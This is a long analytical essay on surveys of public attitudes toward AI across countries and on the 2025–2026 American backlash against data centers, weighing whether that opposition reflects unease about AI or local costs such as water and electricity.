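Comparisons between rich and poor people, or trusting and distrustful people, can mislead because the groups differ in many other ways. For example, Fox News found in 2026 that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of all voters. The richer voters may like AI because they feel secure, or because more of them use it. Researchers try to separate these explanations by including all the characteristics in one statistical model.

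*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports a survey of over 1,500 American workers. In total, 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general and 24% called it a threat to their own career. Workers who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs. Workers who were dissatisfied with their career, thought good jobs were hard to find, or thought America no longer valued hard work were 18 to 26 points more likely to see one. The difference was 13 to 19 points for workers who earned less than $50,000, lived in rural areas, or did service work.

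EIG then divided the explained variation among these predictors by adding them to the model in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Suppose that pessimistic beliefs alone explain 10% of the variation in worry, AI use alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 14%. Beliefs add 10 points if they go in first and 6 if they go in second, so their share is the average, 8 points. AI use adds 8 points if it goes in first and 4 if it goes in second, so its share is 6.

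EIG assigns beliefs a 47% share, AI use about 37%, and income and other personal characteristics about 16%. These shares add up to 100%, so they divide only the variation in worry that the model explains. In the example above, beliefs would account for 57% of the explained variation but only 8% of the total. EIG therefore overstates its result when it says that beliefs explain about 47% of worries about AI and the labor market.

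The result still gives some support to the economic form of the second link, because people who are dissatisfied with their careers usually have reasons other than AI. The other two beliefs are weaker evidence. AI may be part of the reason people say good jobs are hard to find. The complaint in the statement about hard work, that "too many people no longer take pride in their work", is about other workers, not elites.

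Makridis's findings seem to contradict EIG's. In four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Workers in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks were also more fearful. However, EIG compared users with non-users, while Makridis compared heavy users with light ones. Both results could hold if people who never use AI are gloomy about it in general, while frequent users see it do their work.

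Makridis also provides the best evidence that insecurity from another source affects fear of AI. Employees who strongly agreed that they were respected at work, or that their organization cared about their wellbeing, were about six to seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to technology. That is a large difference, since only 19% of workers had this fear. The study follows the same workers over time, so a gloomy personality can't explain the result. But a company that plans to replace its staff may also start treating them worse, in which case AI would explain both the worse treatment and the fear. The study also covers only people's fear for their own jobs, which is a small part of the national unease.

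*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and others that tested more directly whether a personal threat changes opinions. The researchers showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. So the threat from AI to their own work changed workers' views on the technology rather than on inequality.

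Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce jobs, and high-skilled workers were only slightly less pessimistic than low-skilled ones. That small difference is hard to explain if people simply generalize from their own prospects.

The largest test of the distrust explanation found evidence against it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted whether people wanted AI regulated, and occupation didn't either. People with higher incomes wanted regulation more. Support was also higher among people who thought AI was risky and people who knew more about it.

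These results call for caution, partly because people can want AI regulated without disliking it. The study's model also includes perceived risk, which may hide an effect of trust. If a woman thinks AI is risky because she distrusts technology companies, and wants it regulated because of that risk, the model will attribute her view to risk. Distrust of government could also have two effects that cancel out, because people who distrust officials may feel less protected from AI but also be less willing to give those officials more power.

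The same study included an experiment that doesn't have these problems. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. Whether government or the companies would be in charge made only about a quarter as much difference. Well-educated, well-paid professionals preferred government to company control more strongly than other people did, which we would not expect if the preference came from ordinary people's resentment of elites.

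### Whether distrust follows from dislike of AI

If people who distrust those in charge also tend to dislike AI, the dislike could have caused the distrust rather than resulted from it. Someone who hates chatbots may come to distrust the companies that make them and be angry with the government for allowing them.

In an experiment, Collins and Jones (2023, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*) found that people trusted police precincts, companies and hospitals less when these institutions used AI. Among young adults, Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell by ten points in the same year that negative views of AI rose by eleven. Dislike of AI may have lowered trust, but the Gallup figures would fit equally well if falling trust had caused the dislike.

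Demand for regulation depends partly on what people think of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. The second group had only about 90 people, so its margin of error is roughly 13 points. Even so, a substantial share of AI's keenest supporters want more regulation for reasons other than dislike of AI.

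The belief that the country is rigged is less open to this objection, because the question doesn't mention AI and social scientists were debating Americans' declining trust in institutions long before ChatGPT. Researchers could test whether such distrust leads to dislike of AI by using a panel survey that measured both before November 2022. If it does, people who already thought the system was rigged should have been more likely to turn against AI during 2023 than people who had the same opinion of AI but more faith in the system.

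## Why attitudes differ between countries

Comparing countries is another way to test the second link, because people in most of them can use the same chatbots but have very different economies and governments. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. Yet people are more anxious in some countries than in others, whereas we might expect them to be about equally anxious everywhere if the technology itself were the cause.

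This doesn't yet show that the anxiety has a source other than AI. The same model might threaten an office worker's job in Sydney and help a Kenyan farmer who could never afford an agronomist, so the two could disagree about AI even if both judged it sensibly. The second link holds only if views of AI follow a country's wider insecurity, distrust or unease about change.

### What the international surveys found

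In 2025, Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question of nationally representative samples in 25 countries (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Interviewers phoned people in most of the richer countries and visited them in most of the others. The table shows the results for 11 countries, along with the share who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. The first three columns don't add up to 100% because some people gave no answer.

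| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
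| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

Pew expanded the survey to 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. According to a Russian news summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), Australia had the largest share of people who were mainly concerned (53%), followed by the United States and Brazil (52% each). The summary lists only five countries where more people were excited than concerned: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

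Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a seemingly opposite result, also from 37 countries. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But the questions differed, since Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in daily life, while Gallup asked about their feelings toward AI. Like Pew, Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

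The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey that covered 32 countries in 2026, asks about the two feelings separately, so a person can report both. Ipsos (2026) gives these regional averages for products and services that use AI:

| | Excited | Nervous | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | +12 |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | +9 |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | −11 |
| North America | 29% | 65% | −36 |

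Nervousness is nearly the same in three of the four regions. Europeans are no more nervous than people in Asia, but far fewer of them are excited. Much of what needs explaining is therefore why some countries have so little hope for AI, and theories about the sources of anxiety may not explain that. The averages hide differences within each region. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% of people in Britain are nervous and 29% are excited, which is close to the North American result. Ipsos' *AI has a PR problem with Americans* calls the United States "a massive outlier", but Britain is nearly as much of an outlier on these figures, and so is Australia in Pew's survey.

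### Support for data centers abroad

The consultancy Public First asked people in 15 countries whether they supported building more AI data centers. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* reports that 26% of Americans did, compared with about 30% in Britain, France and Germany, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria.

Public First's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", but the support figures provide little evidence for this. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* gives the total sample as more than 18,000, or about 1,200 people per country if Public First divided it evenly. With samples of that size, even perfectly random ones, chance alone could produce a gap of three or four points between two countries. The gap between American parties is larger.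 Among Trump voters, who are keener on data centers than the British are, 37% wanted more of them, compared with fewer than a quarter of Harris voters.

The slides could still be right if Europeans who don't support data centers are mostly indifferent, while Americans who don't support them oppose them. Support figures alone don't distinguish indifference from opposition.

### Who gets into an international sample

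The Daily Caller account gives no details of how Public First recruited its respondents, which matters most for the countries with the highest support. An online panel can reach nearly every kind of person in Britain, but in Nigeria it misses everyone who is offline. The Nigerians it reaches are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than the country as a whole, and probably fonder of technology. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI.

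Suppose an online panel could reach only the best-connected 40% of Nigerian adults, and that 74% of them support more data centers, compared with 40% of everyone else. National support would then be 0.4 × 74 + 0.6 × 40 ≈ 54%. That is 20 points below the panel's result but still double the American figure, so a biased sample could explain part of the gap between the two countries but not all of it.

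Ipsos also recruits most of its respondents online. According to its method notes, its samples in several middle-income countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Its Indian sample comes largely from towns and cities. Ipsos found 79% of Indians excited about AI products. In Pew's face-to-face survey, only 16% of Indians were mainly excited, and 39% were equally excited and concerned. The questions differ too, so the sample doesn't account for the whole gap, but the 79% mostly leaves out rural Indians and so doesn't represent the country as a whole.

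Pew's method has the opposite problem, because it includes people who know nothing about AI. In 2025, fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question about concern. India's 19% on that question therefore understates how worried Indians are compared with Americans, nearly all of whom answered. Among Indians who answered, the figure is 26%. Gallup, which wrote new AI questions for its World Poll, treats it as an open question whether people who don't use AI can give meaningful answers, and whether its definition of AI works equally well in different countries.

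### Habits of answering

People in some countries are more likely to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. This may be affecting the Ipsos figures for Asia-Pacific, where the share who said they were excited and the share who said they were nervous add up to 116%, so at least 16% must have said they were both. In Europe the two shares add up to only 89%. A habit of saying yes raises both shares, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. The regions still differ by up to 48 points on the resulting figure.

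East Asian respondents also have a reputation for choosing the middle of a scale. Pew's middle answer was most popular in South Korea and Japan, but Germany came third. Among respondents who leaned one way or the other, 58% in South Korea were excited, compared with 36% in Japan and 17% in the United States. Answering habits can move a country several places in a ranking, but they are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

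### Economic growth and fear for jobs

A popular explanation is that people welcome AI where the economy has been growing and they expect the growth to continue. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on the previous year's survey, concludes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". But the outlook it refers to is what people think AI will do for the economy. People who expect AI to make their country richer are naturally more excited about it, so this link is little evidence that general optimism about the economy shapes attitudes to AI.

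Actual economic growth matches attitudes to AI in some countries but not in others. Italy and Greece have had two dismal decades economically and are among the most worried countries, while India has grown fast and is among the least. But Japan's economy has stagnated for longer than Italy's, and few Japanese are mainly concerned about AI. Poland has had one of Europe's best growth records since the 1990s, yet Poles are slightly more concerned than people in the median country in Pew's survey. Nigeria has had a hard decade economically, but Nigerians are enthusiastic about AI.

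Nigeria and India are also a problem for the simplest economic version of the second link, that insecurity makes people fear AI. If it were true, we would expect the most fear where most people have no savings and no unemployment insurance, but people in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful. A defender could reply that people fear AI when they have a comfortable position to lose, which is reasonable but is a different theory.

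People in rich countries may also have more to lose from AI in particular. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* points to North America's large white-collar sectors, such as law, finance and media. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that more people expect job losses in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. If this is why people in rich countries worry more, their worry is about AI specifically and does not support the second link.

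None of these explanations fits South Korea. According to АПН, 76% of South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the joint highest share with Australia, and 54% expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any country surveyed. Australians have almost the same expectations, and more of them are mainly concerned about AI than in any other country, but South Koreans are more excited than concerned. This suggests that people can expect AI to destroy jobs without turning against it. South Koreans may think their country as a whole will gain, since its companies make many of the memory chips that AI needs.

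### Trust in regulators

Trust in regulators is a better predictor of a country's attitude to AI. Across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, the correlation between the share who trust their own country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned about it is about −0.51. The pattern also holds among individuals. In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited had this trust, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

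However, the national correlation depends heavily on India and Greece, which have the most and the least trust. Without them, it weakens to about −0.35, which could be due to chance with 23 countries.

There is also reason to doubt that trust in regulators explains attitudes to AI. People who are excited about AI are also more likely to trust foreign powers to regulate it. Among Brazilians, 58% of those who are mainly excited trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 30% of those who are mainly concerned. Trust in the United States seems unlikely to make Brazilians less concerned about AI. More likely, people who like AI think almost anyone could manage it, or some people are more trusting in general.

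### Age and experience at work

In 18 of the 25 countries, older people were more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned. Nigeria's population is far younger than Italy's, so age must explain some of the difference between them. But age can't explain most of the variation, because people of the same age also differ widely between countries. Among adults under 35, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of Greeks and 14% of Japanese.

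Young Americans were more concerned about AI than any other young adults for whom Poushter and colleagues give a figure, but Americans aged 50 and over were less concerned (54%) than Brazilians, Greeks, Italians or Australians of that age. Any explanation of why Americans dislike AI therefore has to account for people in their twenties in particular, which a national mood of distrust or decline doesn't obviously do.

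Experience of AI at work may also explain some of the difference, perhaps because people in some countries have found it useful and stopped worrying. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria use AI at work, compared with 58% globally. But the Indian employees surveyed must be an unusual group, since most Indian adults told Pew they had heard nothing about AI or gave no answer. People may also have been enthusiastic about AI before they used it, as with American users.

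### Why a few dozen countries can't settle it

With 25 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A researcher who tries 20 national characteristics should expect one of them to pass by luck. The characteristics also come in bundles, because rich countries tend to have older populations, slower growth and more office jobs, and no statistical method can do much to separate them with so few cases. And the cases aren't fully independent. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States share a language and a good deal of news, so their similar worries are worth less than four separate observations. (English is also Nigeria's official language, so this can't be the whole story.)

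A pattern between countries can be the opposite of the pattern within them. In Pew's 2025 figures, countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to be slightly more concerned, with a correlation of about 0.36. Within many of the same countries, people who have heard a lot are more likely to be excited. The national figures therefore don't show that learning about AI makes people worry, and the opposite may be true. National patterns for insecurity or distrust could also reverse within countries. To test whether insecure people are more worried about AI, researchers would have to compare them with more secure people in the same country, and see whether the result repeats in other countries.

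Changes over time are somewhat more informative than levels, as in American polls. Ipsos found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. АПН reports that young people account for the recent growth in concern in Pew's surveys, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Explanations of the shift among young Americans that rely on American politics or the American job market are therefore incomplete. The five countries have little in common economically, but all have seen the same rapid progress in AI. This modestly supports the view that people are reacting to AI itself, or to what they hear about it.

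## How data centers became a national dispute, and the argument that it is about AI

The first link is about what unease about AI leads to, and the second is about where it comes from. The main example of the first is a revolt against data centers that spread across the United States in little more than a year.

### How fast opinion turned

Polls with different wording give very different figures for how many Americans oppose a local data center, so the trend has to be measured by pollsters who have repeated the same question, as at least five have. The Virginia figures below come from a poll by *The Washington Post* and George Mason University's Schar School, reported in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* by Halper, Clement and colleagues. The Pew figures come from Kennedy's *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (2026).

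| Pollster | Measure | Earliest | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap Pro | Voters opposed to a data center near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Post-Schar School | Virginia voters comfortable with a new data center in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% (March 2026) |
| Public First for POLITICO | Opposed to a data center within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 41% (July 2026) |
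| Annenberg | Adults opposed to new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Pew | Adults who say data centers are mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (August 2026) |
| Pew | Mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (August 2026) |
| Pew | Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (August 2026) |

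Heatmap Pro, the data arm of the climate news company Heatmap, has surveyed registered voters four times. Its pollsters tell respondents that data centers house the servers behind "the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence", then ask whether they would support or oppose one near where they live. Common Dreams describes this as a question about "AI data centers", but the pollsters mention AI only as the last of three uses.

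Between the first and last of these surveys, the share of voters who would strongly support a local data center fell from 13% to 4%. Justin Slaughter, an executive at a venture capital firm, was astonished that opponents were converting supporters "not just to neutral but to opposition". The surveys show that many supporters did switch. In August 2025, 43% of voters were in favor, 42% were opposed and about 15% were undecided. If every undecided voter had become an opponent, opposition would have reached only 57%, roughly 18 points below its level in the last survey. So at least roughly 18% of voters must have gone from support to opposition within a year.

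More than half of the rise in opposition came in one spring. Heatmap found 52% opposed in February 2026 and about 70% by late May. The Annenberg researchers found their jump at around the same time, when views of AI itself were hardly changing. Anyone who attributes the opposition to AI has to explain why it rose then.

Opposition to data centers in Virginia is hard to explain simply as fear of the unfamiliar. The state already had hundreds of them in 2023, most of them outside Washington, and voters were happy to have more. Voters have since turned against data centers, even in regions far from that cluster. Among Democrats, the share who would be comfortable with a new one fell by 44 points to 28%. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs also fell, from 61% to 37%.

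Some of the change in Pew's figures may come from people hearing about data centers for the first time. In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them, and Pew didn't ask those people about their effects. The 30% of all adults who said data centers were bad for quality of life nearby were about 40% of those who had heard of them. If everyone had heard of data centers by August, and the newcomers judged them as the others had in January, the figure would have risen to about 40%, but Pew found 49%. Either people who already knew about data centers had become more negative, or the newcomers were almost twice as likely to call them bad as the others had been in January.

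For home energy costs, the same calculation gives about 50%, which is what Pew found. Greater awareness could therefore explain that whole rise, but it probably explains less, because Kennedy reports that many Americans are still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

Opposition to data centers has grown among voters in both parties, but more among Democratic voters. Public First found that it rose from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Among Donald Trump's voters it rose from 26% to 33%, according to BTW Media. The gap between the two groups grew from seven points to 20 in six months, so data centers are becoming a partisan issue.

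### From county meetings to the ballot

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. In the first three months of 2026 it counted 75, worth $130 billion, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of opinion, since a delayed project may still go ahead and the count can rise just because developers propose more. But some defeats were large. In April 2026, Prince William County in Virginia stopped defending in court the zoning changes for a 1,700-acre campus of up to 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield.

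By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. State politicians were slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until the fall of 2027 on data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul said in May that this was "a local decision for municipalities", but in June legislators passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. In July, Hochul instead issued her own order, which suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centers that would use at least 50 megawatts.

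Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, followed in August by halting data center approvals until state bodies had audited the projects seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but many others fell outside the order (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). By mid-November, state environmental regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

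Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. In a Heatmap poll of voters in May, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backed the idea. Support depends heavily on what other options a pollster offers, but it is striking that most Republicans would back a proposal from two politicians on the left.

On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Opponents of data centers had also won all six local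 votes held earlier in the year.

Of the 41 measures, 40 had restrictive results, but the towns that voted aren't a representative sample of the country. A town whose residents are content with its data center has little reason to hold a vote, and 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 were also non-binding.

Ballots also don't record voters' reasons, so the following two accounts of the same votes are interpretations. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the results to electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution.

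### The argument in four steps

The argument that the dispute is really about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Many Americans are uneasy about AI but have almost nowhere to object to it. An AI model has no address, and no county board holds a hearing before a company releases one.
2. A data center has an address, and it often needs permits that involve a public hearing.
3. The officials at that hearing can weigh complaints about water, noise and power, but not about the future of work.
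4. So people who are uneasy about AI oppose the data center, and they express their unease as complaints about water, noise and power.

Brookings quotes the headline of Bolotnikova's June 2026 Vox article, which contains the first two steps of the argument: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

New York illustrates the third step. ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers* reports that Hochul's order responds to concerns about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, and requires the state to study the environmental effects of data centers. In Orangetown, a suburb of New York City, DataBank wanted to expand its data center by 15 megawatts, too little for the order to apply. After months of public outcry, the planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, the Rockland County Business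 Journal reports. The board could grant residents that review regardless of why they were angry.

But the third step applies much better to planning boards than to legislatures, which can name AI. A Vermont bill, as introduced, would have halted "AI data centers" until July 2030, and the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has artificial intelligence in its title. Oklahoma legislators were also free to name AI, but their bill would stop construction until November 2029 while a state commission studies water supply, utility rates, property values and the choice of sites.

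If the rules of zoning hearings kept AI out of the discussion, people should bring it up more with pollsters, who don't impose those rules. But The Federalist, which thinks the real fear is of AI, concedes that people tell pollsters they are mainly concerned about things like water, electricity, pollution and the loss of farmland. A defender of the argument can reply that people repeat to pollsters what they have picked up from local campaigns. That may be so, but that claim needs its own evidence.

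Some campaigners state the wider worry openly. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that welcomed the New York legislature's bill, complained that data centers use huge amounts of fresh water, pollute the air, "threaten our jobs" and raise electricity bills.

The argument is weakest at its fourth step. The first three steps explain how unease about AI could be expressed as a complaint about water, but they don't show that this happens. A woman who cares only about her well would say the same things at a hearing as a neighbor who is frightened of AI and has been told to talk only about water. Hearing transcripts are therefore nearly useless as evidence for either side.

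### One word, several diagnoses

People who accept some version of the argument disagree about what the data center stands for, and so about what to do.

A Brookings commentary argues that the dispute over data centers is about the power of a few companies. It compares AI with social media, where executives made the rules for everyone else, and argues that democratic institutions should control AI this time. On this view, a county board can express opposition by rejecting a data center, but the problem has to be solved through national politics.

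Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, describes a more practical motive. He told Bove that people with no data center nearby now oppose them too, because they "consider that stopping data centers is the way to stop AI development". If he is right, reducing fan noise and electricity prices won't satisfy these opponents.

Bove pairs Vila's remark with a finding from Milltown Partners, the firm that advises AI companies, that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. This may be weaker support for the argument than it sounds, because Bove also reports that 8% of all Americans say they know for sure that they live near one. If the two figures are comparable, opponents are about as likely as other Americans to live near a data center. People also often don't know that they live near one, since 38% of Americans are within five miles of a data center, according to Pew.

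Milltown's other results don't single out AI either. As reasons to oppose data centers, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills, and 59% cited the feeling that companies will keep most of the gains from AI. Only the second reason is about AI, and it concerns who profits. Public First's slides show another change in beliefs about the facilities themselves, as more Americans have come to see them as drains on resources.

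Other researchers are studying what would win public support for data centers. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute has asked people what payment they would want in return for their support, and tested which kinds of investment they would like from developers. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) also concludes that people who evaluate a data center are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". If so, a new park shouldn't change their opinion much, although people do sometimes accept money from companies they dislike.

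The Federalist draws almost the opposite conclusion. It grants that over 20 years data centers in Quincy, Washington, reduced poverty and helped pay for a high school and a hospital, but says such facts won't persuade anyone who fears what AI will do. The fear it expresses is partly political. It argues that citizens who can't support themselves by working would become dependents, and that self-government would end. It therefore says supporters of data centers should answer the fear of AI instead of advertising the tax revenue.

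According to The Federalist, some conservatives dismiss complaints about data centers' water use and pollution because those complaints sound like the environmental left. A conservative who says the real issue is work and self-government can oppose data centers without sounding like an environmentalist.

In February, Emmet Penney, a historian of nuclear power at a right-leaning think tank, told Heatmap that AI will bring change and that a data center therefore stands for "a loss of control over everyday life". He compared opposition to data centers to the movement against nuclear plants, which also focused on environmental dangers that he said turned out to be minor.

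In February, Heatmap found that opponents of data centers outnumbered supporters by 20 points among rural Republicans and by eight among other Republicans. Penney also has a simpler explanation for this gap, which is that city dwellers are used to change, but in rural areas any change stands out. A large warehouse would stand out too, so there is reason to doubt that AI explains the rural opposition.

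### Objections to the argument

Residents who complain about their bills may reasonably resent being told that they are really upset about something else. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, largely accepts the reasons they give but thinks some are overstated. One grievance Tran lists has little to do with AI or water. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a planned Microsoft data center for more than a year before residents found out from public records. People might be furious about that whatever the company was building.

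A complaint about data centers can be mistaken but sincere, which the argument makes easy to overlook. Penney thinks the worry about water is exaggerated, and the LessWrong essay on data centers holds that rebutting complaints about costs changes few minds, but neither point shows that the complaints are insincere. Geoff Doyle, who lives in Oneonta, New York, blames data centers for his electricity bill, which was $250.13 in October 2025 and $528.57 in July 2026, according to NationofChange. He could be wrong about the cause, since people with air conditioning tend to use more electricity in July than in October. But if he believes data centers raised his bill, that is his reason for complaining, and there is no need to look for a deeper one.

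Even if electricity bills aren't the main reason people oppose data centers, it doesn't follow that AI is. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), many Americans care most about how a data center would affect life in their community. Some opposition also began long before the current backlash. Mahoney describes the November votes as part of a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years. Their concern about pollution predates the dislike of AI, so it can't be a disguise for it.

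Defenders can answer some of these objections without insulting anyone by claiming only that AI is one of several reasons, but they still have to show that it is the main one.

Another objection is that the argument suits companies that would rather talk about the public's mood than about their own costs. A developer can respond with advertising if it thinks residents are anxious about the future, but may have to pay for power lines if it accepts that they are worried about bills.

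But the industry mostly hasn't behaved this way. Its trade group runs a national advertising campaign called America Connects, and Heatmap describes a typical ad as promising jobs, tax revenue, lower bills and very little water use. Tran reports that the largest AI developers signed a non-binding agreement with the White House to pay the full cost of the new power their data centers need. The Federalist makes the reverse accusation, that the technology industry's friends on the right talk about tax revenue and water to avoid talking about AI. The ads fit that complaint better, although companies may be answering the objections they hear most.

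The argument that the data center dispute is about AI may be true even though it is convenient. It also suits people who want stricter national rules on AI, because it gives them allies in hundreds of towns.

The most damaging objection is the one that also troubles the theory of displaced emotion: almost any complaint can be made to fit.

In November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure that requires public approval for any development exceeding 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It would cover a factory of that size as well as a data center. The natural reading is that the measure's backers cared about size. Someone who thinks the dispute over data centers is really about AI can reply that the backers cared about AI and chose terms that would stand up in law. The text fits both readings equally well, so supporters of the AI explanation can be credible only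 if they say in advance what Grove City could have done that would count against it.

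## The reasons opponents give and the local costs behind them

When pollsters let opponents of data centers answer in their own words, most talk about resources and pollution rather than AI. Gallup asked members of its panel an open-ended question in April 2026, and Jones reports that half of opponents complained that data centers use too many resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, which in Gallup's count includes noise. About one in five named effects on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share named economic harms, such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI made up most of the rest.

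Researchers at the University of Virginia also asked an open-ended question, and the most common words in opponents' answers were "water", "resources" and "environment". They also listed five factors, including AI development, and asked how much each had influenced people's judgment. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had played a part. So most opponents agree that AI influenced them if a pollster brings it up, but most don't bring it up themselves. About as many supporters said all five had played a part, which suggests that many people just agree that everything on a list matters.

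The ranking of complaints also changes when people choose from a list. For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people in March to pick their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Issues & Insights (2026) reports a summer poll in which 37% said higher electricity costs would concern them most if a large data center came to their community, and 21% said demand on the grid. In Gallup's open question, water and energy tied, and bills were only one item in a category that a fifth of opponents mentioned. Gallup's figures cover only opponents, which may explain part of the difference.

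Those two lists seem to have left out a complaint that is common online. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with more than 100,000 comments, and used an AI model to classify them. Arguments about scarce resources made up 43% of the case against data centers, and arguments about secrecy and the choice of sites made up 34%. Neither cluster is about AI itself, and the two smaller ones are about politics and corporate accountability. The method may have favored this result, because the researchers told the model to count a post as opposed if it expressed concern about resources, costs or health, but gave it no such rule for concern about AI.

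Environmental complaints and dislike of AI may not be fully separate. In July 2026, 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Only about three in ten adults were that concerned about meat production or air travel (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*).

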